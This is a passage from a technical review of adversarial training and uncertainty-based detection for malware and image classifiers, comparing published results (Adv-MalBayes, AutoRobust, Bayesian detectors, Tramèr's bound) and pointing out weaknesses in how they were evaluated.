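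A larger budget would cover more edits but also more harmless programs. If the detector must flag the malicious program at every value up to 0.7, it must also flag an otherwise identical harmless program with a value of 0.7. Robustness to a large budget can therefore conflict with a low false positive rate.

Part of this conflict comes from the features, and no training method can remove it. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) divides the damage from an attack into two parts. Feature vulnerability is the rise in the lowest error that any classifier could achieve with the given features. Learning vulnerability is the remaining damage, which retraining on attacked files could remove. Suppose an attack raises the best classifier's error from 1% to 30%, and the best possible retrained classifier would have an error of 6%. Of the 29 percentage points added, 5 are feature vulnerability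 and 24 are learning vulnerability, and a better posterior could reduce only the learning vulnerability.

A single perturbation budget for every feature is also questionable, because it can be too small for features that are easy to change and needlessly large for the others. *Adversarial robustness with nonuniform perturbations* notes that an attacker may be unable to change some features without breaking the program, and argues for budgets that vary by feature.

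The argument also requires the detector to resist every attack within the budget. Adv-MalBayes missed 37% of SOREL-20M malware at a budget of 0.1, so this premise fails for those files even if every real edit stays inside the budget. For the other files, PGD may have missed a successful attack. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the inclusion claim in 2024 but relied on uncertainty instead, partly because adversarial training can reduce a detector's performance on ordinary files.

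### Tests on altered programs

Doan, Yang and colleagues also tested the detectors on two sets of altered malware. Set A has 7,137 programs, all altered in one fixed way. Set B has 1,001 programs altered by a stronger method from *Adversarial robustness with nonuniform perturbations*. The table gives the percentage of each set that the detectors caught.

| Detector | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
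| LightGBM | 92.5 | 11.2 |
| One network, ordinary training | 69.5 | 74.9 |
| Bayesian networks, ordinary training | 72.5 | 83.1 |
| One network, adversarial training | 92.6 | 91.8 |
| Adv-MalBayes | 99.9 | 99.9 |

On set B, adversarial training raised detection by about 17 points, both for a single network and for the Bayesian networks. Using several Bayesian networks instead of a single network added about 8 points, with or without adversarial training.

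These results are some evidence that training on vectors can carry over to real programs. They are weaker evidence that Adv-MalBayes resists an attacker who knows the detector, because neither set was made to evade it. Every file in set A was altered in the same way, and another team had published set B in 2021. An ordinary undefended network caught three quarters of set B, and Adv-MalBayes caught only 63% of SOREL-20M malware under a direct PGD attack. The 99.9% figure is also reported without a false positive rate.

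### When feature-space training fails

Training on gradient attacks gave almost no protection in a test with a different kind of detector. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) studied a model that is part of a widely used commercial antivirus. The model classifies each program from a report of what it did while running in an isolated virtual machine, including the files it opened and the system functions it called. The dataset contained reports on 8,600 harmless and 17,600 malicious Windows programs.

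The attacker used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. It could change the report only in ways that a working program could have caused, and could make at most 1,000 or 2,000 changes. These limits are generous, since an average report has about 1,000 entries. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against the detector that separates malware from harmless programs.

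| Training | Success, 1,000 changes | Success, 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Adversarial, gradient attacks | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Adversarial, feasible changes (AutoRobust) | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues accept that working programs correspond to only a subset of the model's possible inputs. They object that most of the effort in gradient attacks goes to inputs that no attacker could produce, while a fixed budget excludes changes that an attacker could make. This problem is especially severe for behaviour reports because they have no maximum length.

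This doesn't refute the results for Adv-MalBayes, which uses a fixed list of features from the file itself. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also altered the reports rather than the programs, after checking on a few programs that such changes were possible. Running a program for every change would have taken about seven years per training session on their equipment, while editing reports took 45 hours. A defender can therefore alter the detector's inputs directly and still restrict training to changes that real programs could cause.

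AutoRobust's near-perfect results also have limits. The malware came from only three families. The final test used a newly trained attacker, but it was given the same kinds of changes that the detector had trained on. A learned attacker may also miss a successful sequence of changes, so a 0% success rate doesn't prove that none exists. The false positive rate is also unclear from the 99.1% accuracy. If a third of the test files are harmless, as in the whole dataset, it could be anywhere from zero to 2.7%.

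### Mixed results on Android

Results on Android malware are more mixed. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks, linear classifiers and decision trees on two datasets. They represented each app either by a long, sparse list of features or by a short, dense one. They trained against feature-space attacks that could change between 5 and 100 features, and tested against two attacks that produce realistic apps.

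Protection depended heavily on which features the detector used. One comparison covered 20 neural networks, each trained with a different attack budget and tested against a realistic attacker with full knowledge of the detector. With the long list of features, 12 of the 20 networks kept more than 50% accuracy, compared with 18 with the short list. One suggested explanation is that training can cover more of the weak spots when there are fewer features.

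Training with a stronger attack did not reliably make detectors more robust. In 137 of 240 comparisons, detectors trained with a weaker attack resisted the realistic attacks better than those trained with PGD. Training with PGD also reduced performance on ordinary apps more. At the largest budget, it lowered one linear classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, from 86.1% to 72.6%.

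Bostani and colleagues also warn against crediting adversarial training with robustness that comes from limits on the test attack. Suppose a hardened detector keeps 70% accuracy and an undefended one keeps 50% when the attacker can change at most 20 features, and the undefended detector keeps 10% when there is no limit. The limit accounts for 40 points of the undefended detector's accuracy, so Bostani and colleagues would subtract 40 from the hardened detector's 70% and credit it with 30%.

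### Building robustness into the features

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proposes building robustness into the features before training. It relies mainly on a monotonic detector, whose malware score never falls when a feature rises. If the designer chooses features that an attacker can only raise, no permitted change can lower the score, so the detector needs no attack budget. The paper also proves that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic detector on some set of underlying features.

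The guarantee covers only the changes the designer considered when choosing the features. A monotonic detector also gives up some useful evidence, because it can't treat anything an attacker could add as a sign that a program is harmless. A harmless program with a few suspicious features may then be hard to recognise as harmless, which could raise the false positive rate.

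## Flagging adversarial inputs by the model's uncertainty

When a Bayesian network misclassifies an attacked input, its sampled networks may disagree about the label, and a detector could then flag the input instead of relying on the prediction. In tests on malware, networks trained with Stein variational gradient descent separated attacked files from harmless ones very well, but the attacks were not designed to keep uncertainty low. On images, attacks have defeated most detectors of this kind, sometimes without targeting the uncertainty score.

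### From disagreement to an alarm

Training data cover only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Networks that fit the data must give similar answers near the training examples, but they can disagree elsewhere. Doan and colleagues argue in their 2024 malware paper that adversarial programs end up in these sparse regions because attackers look for the smallest change that gets a program past the detector while keeping the program functional. The sampled networks should then disagree, which raises the mutual information.

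The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the input through several sampled networks and compute a score, such as predictive entropy or mutual information.
2. Compute the same score for clean validation inputs, and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them exceed it. For a false positive rate of 1% with 10,000 validation inputs, the threshold is roughly the hundredth-highest score.
3. Flag every new input that scores above the threshold.

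None of these steps needs attacked examples, so the method avoids the extra computation of adversarial training. But a harmless input can get a high uncertainty score just because it is unusual. Doan and colleagues found that networks trained on Android malware from 2010 to 2012 were more uncertain about malware from 2022 and 2023. They present this as a useful sign that a detector needs retraining, but new harmless software could also raise the networks' uncertainty.

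### Image detectors from 2017 to 2021

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and scored it by the variance of the predictions. They combined this score with a measure of how densely training images of the predicted class surround the image in the network's last hidden layer. The combined detector, trained on attacked images, had an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. The harmless images included some with random noise, so the detector could not succeed just by recognising noise.

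The density score was needed because uncertainty sometimes failed badly as a way to detect attacks. On CIFAR-10, an attack that stopped as soon as the prediction was wrong raised the uncertainty of 83% of images, but a version that continued well past that point raised it for only 4%. An attacker can therefore evade the uncertainty score by continuing after the prediction is wrong, even without knowing that a detector exists.

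Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this detector and nine others. On MNIST, the dropout score caught 96% of images from two weak attacks, with a false positive rate below 1%. For a stronger attack not designed to evade the detector, it caught 75% of images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. They then searched for images that many dropout networks would assign to the same wrong class, and 98% of these evaded the detector. The changes to CIFAR-10 images had to be about five times larger than for an undefended network, but were still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors not completely broken.

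Their first attempt to evade the dropout score had failed because the attack's objective was hard to optimise, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. A detector may therefore withstand an attack aimed at it only because the attack was badly built.

*Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) compared four ways of approximating the posterior and added a third uncertainty measure, the variation ratio, which is the share of sampled predictions that differ from the most common one. All three measures rose under attack, but the only attack tested was the one-step fast gradient sign method on MNIST. Random noise raised them similarly, so a high score may not indicate an attack.

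Smith and Gal tried to explain why mutual information seemed to work, identified cases where dropout fails and proposed ensembles as a remedy. One of their experiments used photographs of cats and dogs, and Feng and colleagues found that its code let information leak between images in a test batch, cropped the noisy images wrongly and applied softmax twice. These errors made the published curves too optimistic. After Feng and colleagues corrected them, detection was no better than chance, and mutual information did no better than predictive entropy.

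*Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) describes BATer, a detector that uses a network's hidden layers instead of its predictions. BATer passes an image through a network with random weights several times, records the outputs of selected hidden layers, and measures how far they lie from those of training images in the predicted class. Li and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, and "reasonable performance" against attacks customised to evade it.

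Under a linear approximation, random weights provably increase the distance between the outputs for natural and attacked images. This doesn't show that detection gets easier, because random weights may also spread out the outputs for natural images. The most useful layers for detection depend on the attack. On CIFAR-10, PGD left the clearest traces in deep layers, while another attack left them in early layers. BATer selects its layers using attacked examples, so it may miss a new attack that leaves its traces in other layers.

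Feng and colleagues describe LiBRe, another detector from 2021, as attaching a Bayesian module to a network. They left LiBRe and BATer out of their tests because neither is a standard Bayesian network.

### Android, PDF and Windows malware

Doan and colleagues tested ten Stein-trained particles, ten separately trained networks, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference, using a dataset of about 135,000 harmless and 15,000 malicious Android apps. One attack produced altered apps intended to keep working, while others, including PGD, changed the feature vectors directly. The attack budget limits the total change to the features, which for binary features is the number changed.

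The table gives the AUC, in per cent, for using mutual information to separate altered malware from harmless files. A single network has no mutual information, so its row uses predictive entropy instead.

| Networks | Altered apps, budget 90 | PGD, budget 30 | PGD, budget 90 | PDF, budget 7 | PDF, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 52.7 | 13.6 | 12.2 | 59.4 | 65.3 |
| Dropout | 63.1 | 17.7 | 15.9 | 60.5 | 67.5 |
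| Variational inference | 74.7 | 18.6 | 16.8 | 75.1 | 76.0 |
| Ensemble | 89.2 | 74.5 | 54.3 | 73.7 | 76.2 |
| Stein-trained particles | 97.3 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 82.1 | 92.6 |

Against PGD at a budget of 90, the exact figures are 97.85% for the Stein-trained particles, 54.34% for the ensemble and 15.85% for dropout. For Windows, Doan and colleagues used the same 1,001 altered programs as in the tests of Adv-MalBayes. They plot the Windows results but do not tabulate them, and describe them as consistent with those for Android.

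An AUC of 50% means the score is no better than chance. An AUC of 15.85% means a randomly chosen attacked file has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one only about 16% of the time, so the dropout networks were usually more certain about the attacked files. Feinman and colleagues' network was also more certain when an attack continued past the decision boundary.

Reversing the rule to flag low uncertainty would raise this AUC to about 84%, but the defender would have to know which attack was coming. Dropout had an AUC of 91% against a different feature-space attack with a budget of 10, and the reversed rule would lower that to 9%.

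Detection only slightly reduced performance on ordinary files, with an F1 score of 93.5% for the Stein-trained particles and 94.5% for a single network. The choice of uncertainty measure mattered less than the choice of networks. On the altered apps at a budget of 90, mutual information beat predictive entropy by less than half a percentage point for the particles but did 7 points worse for dropout.

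### Why the malware results may be too good

Doan and colleagues attribute the particles' lead to the push that keeps their weights apart. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the image experiments by D'Angelo and colleagues, where the same kind of push did not make ensembles more diverse. Doan and colleagues report no run without the push, so its effect on detection is unknown.

They also measured diversity directly and found that the particles had the most. Their measure is the KL divergence from each network's prediction to the average prediction, computed on altered apps. Averaged over the networks, this is exactly the mutual information:

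(1/M) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

where p̄ is the average prediction. The result therefore shows that the particles had high detection scores on attacked files, which the AUC had already implied. It isn't separate evidence that diversity causes better detection.

On PDF files, raising the attack budget from 7 to 8 increased the particles' AUC from 82.1% to 92.6%, which suggests that the attacks were weak. An attacker with a larger budget can still make a smaller change, so a well-chosen attack should never become easier to detect as the budget grows. The attacks aimed to change the classification and did nothing to keep the uncertainty low. Doan and colleagues describe no attack on the uncertainty score and don't claim that uncertainty alone is a strong defence.

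They also cite contrary evidence from a 2021 study of Android malware by Li, Qiu and others, in which models that preserve uncertainty helped to detect changes in the data over time but struggled with adversarial examples.

### High AUC, no detections

These AUCs don't show how the detectors perform at the low false positive rates that malware detection requires. A detector can have a high AUC and still fail at those rates. Suppose hypothetical detector A scores 2% of harmless inputs above every attacked input and the rest below. Detector B scores 60% of attacked inputs above every harmless one, and the remaining attacked inputs have the same distribution of scores as harmless inputs. A has the higher AUC, 0.98 against 0.80, but at a 1% false positive rate it catches no attacks, while B catches about 60%.

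| Detector | AUC | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | Attacks caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 62% |

Detector A catches no adversarial inputs at a false-positive rate of 1% because its highest scores all belong to harmless inputs. Detector B is far more useful at that rate, despite its lower AUC.

The lowest detection rate that an AUC allows is easy to calculate. Suppose the detector catches a share t of attacks at a false positive rate of f. To the left of f, the ROC curve can't be higher than t, and to the right it can't be higher than 1. The area is therefore at most f·t + (1 − f), which gives

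t ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC)/f

For an AUC of 97.85% and a false positive rate of 1%, the right-hand side is negative, and a similar argument gives an upper limit of 98.8% on the detection rate. The Stein-trained particles could therefore detect anywhere from none of the attacked apps to nearly all of them. At a false positive rate of 5%, they must detect at least 57%. Nguyen and colleagues would allow a deployed product a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. Guaranteeing any detections at that rate requires an AUC above 99.9%, slightly higher than the particles' best result, 99.89% against one feature-space attack.

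Doan and colleagues plot some of the curves but give no detection rate at a fixed low false positive rate. Among the studies of Bayesian detectors discussed here, Carlini and Wagner's test of the dropout score comes closest to doing so, with a false positive rate below 1% on images. They recommend that every study report at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, but malware detection needs a false positive rate ten times lower.

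### Attacks on the uncertainty score

Feng and colleagues tested detection with the four inference methods from their classification experiments. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected the most uncertain ones first, with uncertainty measured by predictive entropy. They measured accuracy on the remaining images and averaged it over rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

If a classifier gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong, its accuracy averages about 50% when a detector rejects images at random. Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5% as the best and worst possible averages, but they treat the accuracy curve as a straight line. If a perfect detector rejects a share r of all images, and r is below one half, the accuracy on the rest is 0.5/(1 − r), so the true limits are about 84.7% and 15.3%.

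The two attacks were ordinary PGD, which is designed only to cause a wrong prediction, and PGD+, a two-stage version. The second stage of PGD+ lowers the model's uncertainty while staying within the original perturbation budget. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
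| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63.2 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| Variational inference | 35.3 | 20.3 | 30.7 | 24.9 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| Function-space variational inference | 38.8 | 17.5 | 30.9 | 24.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

Most of these detectors did much worse than random rejection, because the networks were more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. Ordinary PGD was usually enough to cause this. With the one-step attack, the averages were between 62% and 89%, which suggests that early successes, such as that of Rawat and colleagues, depended on weak attacks.

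Hamiltonian Monte Carlo averaged 60.2% on MNIST under PGD+, which is better than random rejection but far from good. Feng and colleagues therefore overstate this result when they say that all methods failed. On Fashion-MNIST, the average fell below 50%. Given the MNIST result, a more accurate posterior may help somewhat, at least on simple images.

They also attacked detectors that use uncertainty to reject unfamiliar kinds of images. They mixed MNIST digits with images of clothing and altered only the clothing images, to make the networks more certain about them. The average accuracy fell from about 84% to between 15% and 20% for three of the methods, and to 47% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The detectors then mostly rejected the familiar digits and accepted the clothing.

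These experiments don't directly refute the malware results, because they included neither ensembles nor Stein-trained particles. But nobody appears to have tried an attack like PGD+ on Doan and colleagues' detector.

### From detection to classification

Detection looks easier than classification because the system only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the advantage is limited. He calls a detector robust on an input if it classifies the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within the attack budget ε. Any such detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust at a budget of ε/2:

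1. If the detector accepts the input, use its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within a distance of ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and use that label.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by at most ε/2. The search must succeed, because the detector accepts the clean image, which is within ε/2 of the attacked one. Any input the search finds is also within ε/2 of the attacked image, so it is at most ε from the clean one. The detector is robust at that distance and has accepted the input, so the input's label must be correct.

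The search is usually far too slow to run in practice. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data, rather than computation, seems to limit robust classifiers. A claim of 90% robustness with detection at 8/255 should therefore be as surprising as a claim of 90% robust classification at 4/255. For CIFAR-10, the best classifier he knew of reached about 79% at 4/255.

He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. Feinman and colleagues' detector implied a classifier with at least 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at half the detector's original budget, where the best known classifier had 36%. A more extreme claim for another detector implied 75% where the best was 30%. The theorem doesn't prove that these detectors fail, but most of the studies had not tested their detectors against attacks designed to evade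 them, and stronger attacks later broke several.

The reverse construction also works, so a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε. Detection can therefore handle perturbations about twice as large. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this well, as one certified classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

The link is even closer for malware because attackers only need to alter malicious files, so a file flagged as adversarial can be treated as malware. A system that raises an alarm when a file looks malicious or when the networks disagree is already a malware classifier, and the conversion requires no search or halving of the budget. Doan and colleagues' detector should therefore face the same tests as any robust malware classifier. Its false alarms also add to those of the original classifier. If the detector and the classifier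 each have a false positive rate of 0.1%, the combined rate can be as high as 0.2%.

Tramèr also gives a way to convert detection results into a robustness claim:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error on clean inputs)

All three rates must refer to the same threshold. An AUC doesn't give the rates at a single threshold, so the main malware results can't be checked this way.

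### A detector from 2026

More recent work has looked for signs of attack other than disagreement between networks. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary network's representation of an image with a coarsely rounded copy. To make the copy, the method converts each pixel value to an integer and rounds it to a neighbouring prime, using a secret key to choose whether to round up or down. At two digits, for example, 0.38 becomes either 0.37 or 0.41. An attack should move the image towards the wrong class in the network's representation but have less effect on the rounded copy. A separate classifier looks for this mismatch.

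The detector was 97.8% accurate against PGD on CIFAR-10. When attackers also tried to hide the mismatch, without knowing the key, accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% across three datasets. If half the test images were attacked and the classifier had a clean error of 5%, Tramèr's formula would give a robust accuracy of at least 91% in the first case, but only 63% to 75% in the second.

The key may not hide much, because at four digits, a resolution that Kaul and colleagues use as an example, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart. The attacker therefore knows each rounded pixel to within 0.0036, less than one brightness step. The proof of detection depends on assumptions about how the network responds to small changes, and the gap it guarantees between clean and attacked images can be zero. None of the six other detectors in the comparison uses Bayesian uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether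 this method works better than one that does.
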